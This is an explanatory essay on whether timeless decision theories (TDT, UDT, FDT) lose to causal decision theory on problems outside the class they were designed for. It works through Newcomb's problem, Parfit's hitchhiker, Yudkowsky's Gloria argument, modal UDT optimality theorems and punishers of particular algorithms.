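# Do timeless decision theories do worse on problems outside the class they were built for?

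## Newcomb's problem, the rival decision theories and the classes of problem they fit

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Most decision theorists agree that an agent should take the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use. The disagreement makes no difference to a choice such as whether to carry an umbrella, because the weather does not depend on the choice in any way. It matters when someone forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast.

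The two established positions are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). A CDT agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects, while an EDT agent chooses the act that would be the best news to learn it had done. A newer family, the timeless decision theories, consists of timeless decision theory proper (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). An agent that follows one of these chooses as if it were settling what its decision procedure outputs, both in itself and in any accurate model of that procedure. These agents do well against accurate predictors. Whether they do worse in other situations, and by how much, depends on how those situations differ from the ones the theories fit.

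### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give a version in *Functional Decision Theory* with a slightly fallible predictor. A predictor is anyone or anything that acts on a forecast of what the agent will choose. The agent faces two boxes, a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). The predictor has already forecast the choice, filled the boxes and left. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise she left it empty. Her forecasts have been right 99% of the time.

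| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the 99% holds equally for people who take one box and people who take two, and let dollars stand for whatever the agent values. The average payoffs are then:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
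- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

One-boxers still do better on average when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If her accuracy is p for both kinds of agent, one-boxers average p × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000, so one-boxers average more whenever p is above 0.5005.

Nobody disputes that this arithmetic describes how the two kinds of agent fare, but people disagree about whether an agent already standing in front of the boxes should use it to decide.

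### How each theory reasons about the boxes

An EDT agent asks how things probably stand given that she takes one box, and given that she takes two. Learning that she had taken one box would be very good news, since box B would then almost certainly be full. Her expected payoff is $990,000 given that she takes one box and $11,000 given that she takes two, so she takes one.

A CDT agent refuses to let the probability of a full box vary with her choice, because by now her choice can't affect what is in the box. The philosopher James Joyce, one of CDT's main defenders, wrote the theory as a formula in the slides of a talk. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, defines the causal expected utility of an act A as

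U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K),

where the sum runs over "dependency hypotheses" K. Each of these is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what she does. In Newcomb's problem two of them matter, box B full and box B empty. Write q for the agent's probability that the box is full. One-boxing then has a causal expected utility of q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which simplifies to q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing wins by exactly $1,000 whatever q is. The predictor can follow this reasoning as easily as anyone else, so she leaves the box empty and the CDT agent usually goes home with $1,000. Causal decision theorists generally accept that their agents end up poorer here, and they deny that this makes the choice wrong.

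Followers of the timeless theories agree with the CDT agent that no signal travels back from the choice to the box, but they disagree with her about what else to hold fixed when imagining a different choice. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure of what the other shows. It would be odd to imagine a different correct answer on one while holding the answer on the other fixed. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, meaning that two things that compute the same function both depend on its output. A predictor's accurate model of the agent is related to the agent as one calculator is to the other. When an FDT agent imagines taking two boxes, she therefore imagines that the model of her also took two boxes and that box B is probably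 empty. She too calculates an expected $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking two, so she takes one.

So far this looks like EDT with a longer explanation. The two come apart where the act is evidence of something that involves no model of the agent. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, uses an invented gene that makes people fond of chewing gum and also prone to fatal throat abscesses. Gum protects against the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of those who chew die of one, against 99% of those who don't; among everyone else the figures are 8% and 11%. Most chewers carry the gene, so news that somebody has taken up gum is bad news about their health. On the usual reading an EDT agent abstains for that reason, while a CDT agent chews. A timeless agent chews as well. The gene is not a forecast of her decision, and it would be there or not there whatever her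 decision procedure produced. (Some defenders of EDT argue that a sufficiently self-aware EDT agent would also chew. As Yudkowsky notes, they believe that the same argument commits her to taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

Yudkowsky and Soares put the three rules side by side. Let V be the value of the outcome and E an expectation. The agent picks the option a that maximises one of the following:

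- EDT: E(V | ACT = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a))

The bar in the first line means ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes she has learned that she did a, and every correlation with a stays in place. The "do" in the other two lines comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable directly, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. A CDT agent sets the variable for her physical act, and the prediction is not downstream of her act. An FDT agent sets the variable for what her decision function outputs, given her probabilities P and a graph G of what depends on what. The act and the prediction are both downstream of that output, but the gum gene is not.

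Yudkowsky and Soares concede a weakness in the third rule. A function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so an agent who asks what would happen if her function had output something else is asking what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. They have no general account of such reasoning. The description of Newcomb's problem supplies the graph G, but they also have no method for working out such a graph from observation, as Pearl has for causes. They describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

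### TDT, UDT and FDT

The three timeless theories give the same answer to Newcomb's problem and differ in what exactly the agent chooses.

- TDT, due to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds to a causal diagram a node for the result of the agent's own computation, and the agent picks the best result for that node in light of what it has observed so far.
- UDT, due to Wei Dai, leaves out the step of revising beliefs on what the agent observes, and the agent judges each possible response by what would follow in all the possible worlds it cares about.
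- FDT, due to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states the shared idea as a single rule about the output of a fixed mathematical function, in a form that philosophers can compare line by line with CDT and EDT.

The theories did not appear in the order listed. Users of the forum LessWrong were already discussing TDT before Yudkowsky published it, and Dai wrote his own proposal partly because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon. *Timeline of decision theory* dates Dai's post to 13 August 2009; the name "updateless" came later. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a program S that receives an input X, meaning all its memories and sense data, and returns an output Y. Any other program that calls S, or something logically equivalent to it, will run differently depending on Y. The universe can count as such a program. S should therefore return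 the output that makes the programs it cares about run the way it likes best.

In a later, repaired version, the agent chooses a policy, a rule that fixes what it does for each thing it might observe. As McAllister (2011) describes the procedure in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before looking at any input, and picks the best one. When an input arrives, the agent looks up the corresponding output. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the theory in the same way, specifying that the agent uses its prior beliefs to judge which policy is best. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that they too prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses among policies.

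Counterfactual mugging shows how choosing a policy can differ from choosing a single act. In Dai's version, someone tosses a coin. On heads, the agent can pay $100. On tails, the agent receives $10,000 if a predictor judges that it would have paid on heads. Once CDT and EDT agents have seen heads and updated on it, they expect paying only to lose them $100, so they refuse. If asked before the toss, they would see the value of agreeing to pay. With a fair coin and a reliable predictor, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing. A UDT agent still chooses by the policy's expected value after seeing heads, so it pays.

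### Parfit's hitchhiker

A story by the philosopher Derek Parfit is the best answer to readers, who often object that superhuman predictors with boxes of money do not exist, because it needs neither. A traveller's car has broken down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver in the area stops, and the traveller promises him a reward on reaching home. The traveller cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does anything that will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he will not pay. He knows this when he makes the promise, and the driver sees it in his face and leaves him there.

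In Yudkowsky's version of the story, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol, and the reward is $100. If the driver is purely selfish and thinks the traveller will pay with probability r, the rescue is worth r × $100 − $20 to him, which is positive only when r is above 20%. At 15% he expects to lose $5 and drives on, and at 60% he expects to make $40 and rescues the traveller. He cares only about whether he will be paid, not about rewarding or punishing a style of thought. He could regard the traveller as a sealed box that may or may not produce $100 when someone carries it out of the desert.

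CDT and EDT both do badly here. A CDT agent who has reached the city refuses to pay, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an EDT agent does no better, because once she knows she is in the city, learning that she had paid would only tell her that she had less money. A timeless agent considers what would follow if her decision procedure produced a refusal when she was asked to pay in the city. A driver who reads her well would have foreseen the refusal and left her in the desert. So she pays, and because she is the sort of agent who pays, the driver gives her the lift.

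The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The agent can see that the benefit has already arrived and must decide whether to give up the smaller sum. Many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes when they could see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that intuitions about such cases depend on the wording. Drivers and lenders who judge whether people will pay are common, and their guesses are usually somewhat better than chance.

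### Three classes of problem

Yudkowsky treats a decision problem as a series of steps that ends in a payoff. He sorts problems by which facts about the agent those steps may use, to show which problems each theory is good for.

In an **action-determined** problem, the steps use only acts the agent has already performed. In his example, an agent named Randy must press one of two buttons. The brown button trips a lever that delivers $1,000, and the orange button pops a balloon that releases $10,000. The press causes the payout, so anyone who presses orange gets $10,000, whatever made them press it. CDT suits these problems exactly, because no other kind of agent can systematically beat a CDT agent that has accurate beliefs about the mechanism.

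In a **decision-determined** problem, the steps may also use the agent's decision-type, which is the choice the agent makes or would make at a given decision, however the agent reaches it. In Newcomb's problem, which is decision-determined, if the predictor fills the boxes at seven and the agent chooses at eight, the mechanism uses the decision-type twice, once to settle what goes into box B and once to settle which boxes the agent takes. The steps do not use the agent's name, genes or manner of thinking. They may involve chance, so a predictor who errs 1% of the time still fits, provided her error rate is the same for all agents who make the same choice.

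Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined. Take any action-determined mechanism and find each step of the form "if the agent did x at decision D, then so-and-so". Rewrite it as "if x is the choice that the agent makes at D, then so-and-so". The agent did x exactly when x is the choice it makes there, so no payoff changes, and the rewritten mechanism uses only decision-types. The translation does not work in reverse. At seven in the morning the agent has not yet done anything with the boxes, so no act exists for the predictor's step to use. (Yudkowsky allows no gap between deciding and acting that the agent could exploit. If a seizure sometimes makes an agent's hand do something else, he counts that as bad luck after the decision.)

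The definition is easy to misapply if one looks at past results instead of the mechanism. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Everyone who has chosen vaccine A was ill for a week, and the few who chose B were ill for a month. But B makes people with another genotype ill for only a day, and by coincidence none of them has ever tried it. The outcome depends on genotype as well as choice, so the problem is not decision-determined, even though everyone who has made the same choice so far has had the same result.

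Yudkowsky's 2010 definition covers only decisions that the agent actually faces at some point. Counterfactual mugging falls just outside that definition, because on tails the agent never gets the chance to hand over $100, but a UDT agent can still handle it. The class that suits the policy-choosing theories is therefore slightly wider than Yudkowsky's, and includes problems that depend on what an agent would have done at a decision it never reaches.

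In an **algorithm-dependent** problem, the payoff also depends on how the agent arrives at its choice. In the milder form of Yudkowsky's example, the Alphabetical Box, a predictor puts a million dollars in opaque box A if and only if she expects the agent to choose by alphabetical order. An agent that takes box A because A comes first finds the million, while an agent that takes it after working out the consequences of each option finds nothing. Because the same choice earns different amounts, no rule that maps choices to payoffs can describe the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude problems of this sort from the ones they consider fair. Some are less contrived, however. Nozick's original statement of Newcomb's problem belongs to this class because it contains a clause about people who decide by tossing a coin.

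The hitchhiker problem also falls partly in this class, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. Some people may blush more readily than others because of how they reason. A traveller may also sincerely but wrongly believe that he will pay, and a driver who reads sincerity will then rescue him and lose $20. The driver would have to be ideal for the payoff to depend only on whether the traveller would pay. Yudkowsky calls the everyday version "decision-contaminated", meaning that the traveller's disposition to pay is one of several things about him that influence how the driver treats him. He thinks this influence is enough to cause problems for CDT. The timeless theories fit this case only approximately, though it is the one that best shows their usefulness in ordinary life.

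### The question

Timeless agents aim to do as well as possible on decision-determined problems, and on the action-determined ones among them they do what a CDT agent would do. Their defenders conclude that an agent loses nothing by moving to the wider class. Chris Leong was less sure. In *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, a short LessWrong post of 22 October 2018 that he labelled as thoughts for further investigation, he granted that these theories solve a broader range of problems than CDT, and rather elegantly. But he asked whether an agent that covers the whole of the wider class can no longer do well on other classes of problem where one would have liked it to.

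## The case that nothing is lost

Yudkowsky gives the fullest argument that an agent loses nothing by abandoning CDT. He uses an invented agent called Gloria, which lets him discuss how well someone who chooses in a certain way does before he asks anyone to accept a theory of how she should think.

### Gloria

In a decision-determined problem, each decision-type leads to a single outcome or, if the mechanism involves chance, to a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Given what the agent values, we can therefore make a table that pairs each decision-type with its expected payoff. The table is the same for all agents, because the mechanism responds the same way to any two agents who choose alike.

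Gloria knows the table of expected payoffs for each choice, and she makes the choice with the highest one. In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 90% of the time, so the table lists $900,000 for taking only box B and $101,000 for taking both boxes.

Gloria takes only box B. A two-boxer will find $1,001,000 one time in ten, when the predictor errs, but no agent does better than Gloria on average. If f(d) is the expected payoff of decision-type d, then Gloria picks the type d* that maximizes f(d). Any rival, however it reasons, also has some decision-type e, so its expected payoff is f(e), which can't be more than f(d*).

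Gloria doesn't have to believe that her choice retroactively fills the box. Yudkowsky suggests imagining her as a short computer program that reads a description of the problem from a file and returns the best decision-type. She does what a CDT agent would commit to in advance if he could. If he hears about the game before the predictor examines him and can make an unbreakable resolution, he will resolve to take one box and will earn as much as she does. She earns more than he does when he learns which problem he is in only after the predictor has acted.

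Yudkowsky extends this argument with Reena, a CDT agent who can make resolutions as broad as she likes. She doesn't know which problems are coming, so she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do on any problem that is decision-determined but not action-determined. The two already act alike on action-determined problems, so Reena now acts as Gloria would on every decision-determined problem. Yudkowsky concludes that Gloria is the kind of agent a CDT agent would wish to be.

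*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) qualifies that conclusion. Suppose somebody copied Reena's program before she made her resolution and now predicts her from the copy. By her own causal reasoning, nothing she resolves today affects what the copy does, so she sees no point in a resolution that assumes otherwise. A CDT agent who rewrites herself will therefore do well against predictors who examine her after the rewriting but still fail against those who examined her before it. This limits how much of Gloria's behaviour a CDT agent can come to endorse, but it doesn't affect the proof that Gloria earns the most.

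Yudkowsky explains Gloria's success by returning to Randy, who can press a brown button for $1,000 or an orange one for $10,000. Suppose that pressing orange also cancels a $1,000,000 deposit due on Wednesday, and that Randy knows this but ignores it when deciding. He presses orange, getting $9,000 more than brown would have paid but losing the million. A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem similarly ignores the fact that the contents of the box depend on the sort of choice it makes. Gloria takes into account everything that depends on her decision-type.

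### Why the wider class seems to cost nothing

On an action-determined problem, the table that pairs decision-types with payoffs is the same as the table that pairs acts with their causal effects, so Gloria and a CDT agent maximize over the same numbers. FDT gives the same answer, because only the act and its effects depend on the decision function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares make the more general point that FDT, CDT and EDT agree in simple settings, where events correlate with the agent's act if and only if the act causes them.

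The same holds for the step from choosing acts to choosing policies. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, one policy available to an agent is to respond to each observation exactly as an agent who updates on it would. An agent who chooses policies will follow that one unless another is better. An agent who decides only after updating has fewer options. For example, once she has seen heads in counterfactual mugging, she won't pay.

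Yudkowsky infers that no minimum degree of transparency is needed before an agent should abandon CDT. He finds "no obvious cost" in taking account of how others respond to one's dispositions, since doing so makes no difference in problems where nobody responds to them. He argues that CDT gets the expected payoffs wrong even if a predictor does only 0.0001 better than chance.

The error may be too small to change the choice. Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right 50.01% of the time. One-boxers then average 0.5001 × $1,000,000 = $500,100, and two-boxers average $1,000 + 0.4999 × $1,000,000 = $500,900. A timeless agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does, though the timeless agent calculates the advantage as $800 instead of the CDT agent's $1,000. Yudkowsky adds that when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how to divide money between several strategies, even a slight error will shift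 the choice slightly.

In a blackmail case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a timeless agent also adjusts to how accurate the predictions are. The blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000, and nothing else can stop the program once it starts. To protect herself, she starts it only if she predicts the agent will pay. An agent who would pay always receives the demand and loses $1,000. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents who would refuse. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is less than $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the demand. If the error rate rises above 0.1%, refusing costs more on average than paying, so the FDT agent pays, as a CDT agent would.

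An agent does gain less from leaving CDT when people judge it purely by its record. Yudkowsky grants that a CDT agent will keep a promise today so that people trust it tomorrow, because keeping the promise causes the trust. Such an agent might also take only box B in one round of a repeated Newcomb's problem to improve its prospects in the next. Incentives like these account for a good deal of everyday trustworthiness.

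A reputation protects a CDT agent only if others judge it by its record alone. If they also respond to involuntary signs of its intentions, such as a blush, CDT leaves that influence out. Reputation can also fail when the agent knows which round is the last. Suppose there are five rounds and the predictor can follow the agent's reasoning. The agent will take both boxes in the fifth round because it has no later round to protect, so the predictor leaves box B empty. The agent therefore gains nothing in the fifth round by taking only box B in the fourth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the agent takes both boxes in all five.

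Yudkowsky also says that his argument would fail if taking account of dispositions made an agent do worse on some other problems. The influence of dispositions would then have to reach a threshold at which it made up for the loss. His claim that even the faintest transparency matters therefore depends on his claim that taking account of dispositions does not make an agent do worse elsewhere.

### What Gloria has to know

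Yudkowsky defines Gloria only for problems that are completely decision-determined and that she has full knowledge of. A CDT agent also needs accurate beliefs, but only about what his acts cause. Gloria must also know who is forecasting her choice, how accurately, and what they do with the forecast. A mistake about any of these can cost her money that a CDT agent would have kept.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a fraud who tosses a coin to decide whether to fill box B. Taking both boxes then earns $1,000 more on average than taking one. An agent who follows Gloria's method but believes the fraud can predict his choice takes only box B and misses the $1,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes whatever he believes about the predictor's skill.

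With the usual stakes, this mistake costs only $1,000. Let s be the agent's probability that the predictor is genuine and 99% accurate. Taking one box has an expected advantage of s × $979,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000, which is positive whenever s is above about 0.1%, so an agent would have to be almost certain of fraud before taking both boxes. The margin is narrower when a predictor offers less. False beliefs can hurt any agent, and a CDT agent who is wrong about which button pays $10,000 also loses. But this particular kind of error doesn't hurt a CDT agent, and the comparison with Gloria leaves such errors out by giving her full knowledge.

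Real cases often fail the other condition, that the problem be completely decision-determined. The everyday hitchhiker case fails it, and Yudkowsky has Gloria answer "not applicable" unless the driver is an ideal predictor. He complains that CDT, by contrast, recommends two boxes without qualification in Newcomb's problem, a case it isn't suited to. TDT is open to a similar complaint, because Yudkowsky offers it as a general theory that agrees with Gloria wherever her conditions hold, and it still makes recommendations where they don't.

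### Which losses count against an agent

An agent can do badly through no fault of its own, so anyone who claims that one theory never loses to another needs to explain which losses matter. Yudkowsky calls a problem fair if he would think an agent less rational for doing worse on it than other agents. He adds that the loss must be systematic, not a single piece of bad luck, and that the agent must be able to foresee it.

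Even foreseeable and systematic losses may not count against a decision theory. In the chewing-gum case, gene carriers who chew die far more often than non-carriers who abstain. A carrier can know this in advance and still be right to chew, since the gum protects her. Her higher risk comes from her genes, so she has no reason to wish she made decisions differently.

We can't use Yudkowsky's definition to determine whether timeless agents lose on fair problems, because applying it requires a prior view about which losses are excusable. Causal decision theorists excuse the CDT agent's loss in Newcomb's problem because they think the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky replies that the predictor doesn't care how people think. Someone who took only box B because it came first in an arbitrary ordering would also find the million. He therefore proposes that agents who make the same decision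 must receive the same payoff, whatever procedure they used to make it. Decision-determined problems meet this requirement. Though his rhetoric sometimes suggests a stronger conclusion, he doesn't claim to have shown that CDT is irrational. He concludes only that a CDT agent who faces such problems will wish it used a different procedure, unless it values its procedure for its own sake.

Yudkowsky and Soares build the structural requirement into their definition of a fair problem. Informally, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. Requiring accurate beliefs excludes the fraudulent predictor, for example. The restriction to behaviour excludes a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT, and the words "at hand" exclude one who pays the same sum to anyone who would take two boxes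 in some other game. Newcomb's problem counts as fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent will do in it.

Proponents of FDT concede that no decision theory beats all the others in every setting, because one can always invent a setting that punishes a given theory. They claim only that FDT appears to do at least as well as CDT and EDT on all fair problems. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem on which FDT loses to a rival.

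Death in Damascus is one of the problems behind this claim. An agent meets Death in Damascus and learns that he will come for her tomorrow. Death has perfectly predicted whether she will stay or flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting in the city she chooses. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her and fleeing costs $1,000. An FDT agent accepts that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000. A CDT agent thinks she would survive in whichever city she expects not to choose. Under a procedure that Joyce defends, she settles on a 49.95% probability of fleeing.

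Yudkowsky and Soares then offer the CDT agent a truly random coin for $1, which would give her an even chance of escaping. She turns it down. She knows Death will find her if she doesn't buy it, but she treats his location as independent of her choice when weighing her options, so she behaves as if she already had an even chance.

Such cases show that FDT can earn more than CDT. They are weaker evidence that FDT never earns less, because the theory's inventors were the ones looking for counterexamples, and they used an informal definition of fairness. Yudkowsky and Soares make their larger claim conditional on someone finding a satisfactory formal definition, and they acknowledge technical obstacles, mainly problems designed to defeat a particular agent.

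### The optimality results

A theorem would be better evidence than a failed search for counterexamples. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, has defined three classes of problem in which one can say exactly what it means for UDT to choose optimally: single-player games drawn as trees, programs with access to a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. He regards the three as basically equivalent, but has not found a corresponding class for ordinary programs.

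The game version is the easiest to picture. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) uses a standard game-theory tree in which either chance or the player moves at each point. Points that the player can't tell apart form an information set, and a strategy must give the same move at every point in the set.

Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor can be drawn as a game tree. A chance move first settles whether the prediction will be right. Then the predictor's model of the agent chooses, and after that the agent herself chooses. Both choice points belong to one information set, so the player has only two pure strategies. One-boxing has an expected payoff of $990,000, and two-boxing has an expected payoff of $11,000. One-boxing is therefore the best strategy, and a UDT agent follows it.

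Little is left to prove once the tree is drawn, because putting the model's choice and the agent's choice in the same information set already assumes that both depend on the agent's decision procedure. The tree also can't represent how the player thinks, so it can't represent an algorithm-dependent problem.

In the other two versions, the agent must work out for itself what depends on its choice by looking for proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. In Soares and Fallenstein's description, the agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it tries the available policies in turn, looking for a proof that adopting the policy leads to that outcome, and it adopts the first policy for which it finds one. If it finds no proof, it defaults to the first policy in its list of policies.

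They apply this to a version of the blackmail case in which a researcher who has the agent's program can deploy a virus. The agent loses $100 million if it pays him and $150 million if it refuses after he deploys it. The agent first looks for a proof that paying leads to a loss of zero and finds none, since the researcher blackmails agents who pay. It then finds a proof that refusing leads to a loss of zero, because the researcher's model of the agent would refuse too and he would never deploy the virus. The agent therefore refuses.

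An agent that reasons about itself in this way can be misled by a valid but useless proof. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 might find a proof that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing. It therefore takes the $5. This makes the proved statement true, but only because a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* avoids the problem with an imaginary device that can determine whether a program will ever stop, and hence whether a statement has a proof. The formal system then can't predict the agent's choice, and the agent takes whatever action the system proves to be optimal, if there is one. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to rewrite such agents as formulas in provability logic, a language for stating what a formal system can prove. The result is known as modal UDT.

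The main theorem about modal UDT, proved by Benja Fallenstein, is that for every "provably extensional" problem, adding some true statement as an axiom lets modal UDT reach the best outcome any agent can reach. A problem is provably extensional if the logic can prove that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. Such problems are the formal counterpart of decision-determined problems.

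*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a stronger form. Take any rival theory and any provably extensional problem. If UDT's formal system can prove what the rival does there and what it gets, UDT does at least as well. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the rival takes action a and gets outcome o, and that the system proves both facts.
2. The system also proves that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. It therefore proves that if UDT takes a, UDT gets o.
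3. UDT searches from the best outcome downwards. If it gets as far as o and a, it has the proof it needs, so it takes a and gets o.
4. If it stops earlier, it has found a proof that some other action leads to an outcome at least as good as o. The system proves only truths, so UDT really does get that outcome.

This is the argument about Gloria again, except that the agent must be able to prove the relevant entry in the table rather than know the table. The assumption of full knowledge remains, since in the original form of the theorem the added axiom can be the table itself. A comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* replaces that axiom with one stating only that the system never proves a contradiction, never proves that it proves one, and so on for some number of steps. But the number of steps required depends on the problem and the rival, and no single number is enough for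 all cases because some problems are built to defeat a given agent.

The theorem also covers less than Gloria's table does. It ranks definite outcomes and doesn't average over chances, so it doesn't cover a predictor who is right 99% of the time. It also doesn't cover a predictor who acts on what she can prove about the agent. If two agents took the same action but she could prove it of only one, they would get different outcomes, so the problem would not be extensional. Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent can out-compute its predictor, raises a similar difficulty.

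### From Gloria to a usable theory

*Third-person counterfactuals* points out that the optimality result is about whether another agent would have done better than UDT, not whether UDT would have done better by acting differently. The first comparison is fairly easy to make sense of, since each agent just does what it does. The second requires a kind of reasoning that FDT's inventors admit they can't explain in general. Gloria doesn't need that reasoning because Yudkowsky gives her the answers in a table.

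Soares and Fallenstein show how hard those answers are to work out. They describe an opponent in a prisoner's dilemma who makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. A human reader sees at once that the opponent's move depends partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance. An agent that started from a detailed physical description of the world would have to recognise its own algorithm in the opponent's workings, perhaps in a different programming language, and then separate out the random part. It would also have to deal with opponents who use only an imperfect model of its algorithm.

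Searching for proofs avoids some of this work, but only where the right proofs exist. Soares and Fallenstein also show that the search can give wrong answers about other agents. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", for a payoff of 1, when "Medium" would pay 2 and "High" would pay 3. Peano arithmetic proves that the program never outputs "Medium", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Medium", it gets 3, or any other payoff. The search may then return "Medium" as the program's best option. UDT doesn't make this mistake about itself. If the proof system could prove that UDT would not choose some policy, the search would find a proof that this policy leads to the best outcome, and UDT would choose it, which is a contradiction.

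Gloria's existence therefore shows that an agent with the right table would match or beat every rival on decision-determined problems, but not that an FDT agent would find that table without being given an accurate graph of what depends on what.

Even for an agent that has the right table, the claim that nothing is lost covers only action-determined and decision-determined problems. In an algorithm-dependent problem, no single table applies to all agents, so the proof of Gloria's superiority doesn't apply. That doesn't show that timeless agents do worse than CDT agents on these problems. The Alphabetical Box doesn't show it either, since a CDT agent who weighs consequences also finds the box empty. Leong's doubt is justified only if a CDT agent earns more than a timeless one on some problems outside the two classes.

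## The case that the gain has a price: agents that punish a way of deciding

Leong points out, and Yudkowsky grants, that for any algorithm one could set up a situation in which somebody punishes exactly that algorithm. Defenders of the timeless theories usually answer that such situations are unfair. Leong replies that the universe is often unfair, so calling a problem unfair doesn't make it rare. He adds that in some plausible situations an agent's way of deciding affects its payoff less blatantly, for instance when others want to be able to predict it. He concludes that the best decision theory may depend mainly on factors other than performance on the class of problems that the timeless theories handle.

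The argument needs a further step to show that the gain comes with a loss, because CDT agents can have enemies too. An agent that switches from CDT to a timeless theory exchanges one set of enemies for another, so it ends up worse off only if the new enemies do enough extra damage to outweigh its gains elsewhere. How much damage they can do depends on what they respond to. They may punish the algorithm itself, pay people for what they would do in some other problem, deceive a model of the agent, or punish anyone who acts like a copy of it.

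### The no-free-lunch theorem

Leong remarks that in a sense "there is no free lunch". The phrase is best known from a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 about algorithms that look for high values of an unknown function by checking one point at a time. They proved that if every possible function on a finite set of points is given equal weight, all algorithms that never check a point twice do equally well on average after the same number of checks.

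The smallest example has two points, left and right, each with a value of 0 or 1, which makes four possible functions. An algorithm that can check only one point finds a 1 in two of the four cases, whichever point it checks. Checking the right-hand point would be better if its value were usually higher, but weighting the four functions equally rules that out.

The no-free-lunch theorem gives only loose support to the idea that whatever a timeless agent gains in Newcomb's problem, it must lose elsewhere. The theorem's functions stay the same whatever algorithm searches them, whereas predictors and punishers respond to the agent. It is easy to produce a version for decision theories, in which all theories have the same average payoff if every way of assigning payoffs to them counts equally. But that average gives a world in which someone pays people to alphabetise as much weight as a world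 in which drivers rescue travellers who will pay. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a LessWrong post in defence of FDT, says that anyone who runs into a no-free-lunch theorem needs a prior, meaning a view about which problems are more likely. Without equal weights, the theorem doesn't imply that gains and losses must balance.

### Punishing the algorithm

In a harsher version of Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence shows a parent two boxes, A with $1,000 and B with $2,000. It will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she chooses by the rule of taking whichever box comes first alphabetically. The superintelligence can observe her thoughts directly, so if she takes box A in order to save her daughter, the daughter dies, because the parent weighed consequences instead of following the alphabetical rule. Yudkowsky thinks a human being might well be unable to save the child, since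 people can't stop themselves from considering consequences.

This threat is equally bad for followers of CDT, EDT and the timeless theories, all of whom weigh consequences. To set them apart, a punisher has to single out one theory. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor who hates "Q-agents", the followers of some theory Q that recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. She inspects each agent before it chooses, then leaves box B empty for a Q-agent and puts a million dollars in it for anyone else. Her decision doesn't depend on which boxes the agent takes, so everyone takes both. Q-agents leave with $1,000 and everyone else with $1,001,000. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a LessWrong post by the user drnickbone, includes the same problem under the name Discrimination, with TDT as the hated theory. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a "mind police"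 case in which a powerful being destroys any agent it judges to be using a particular decision theory.

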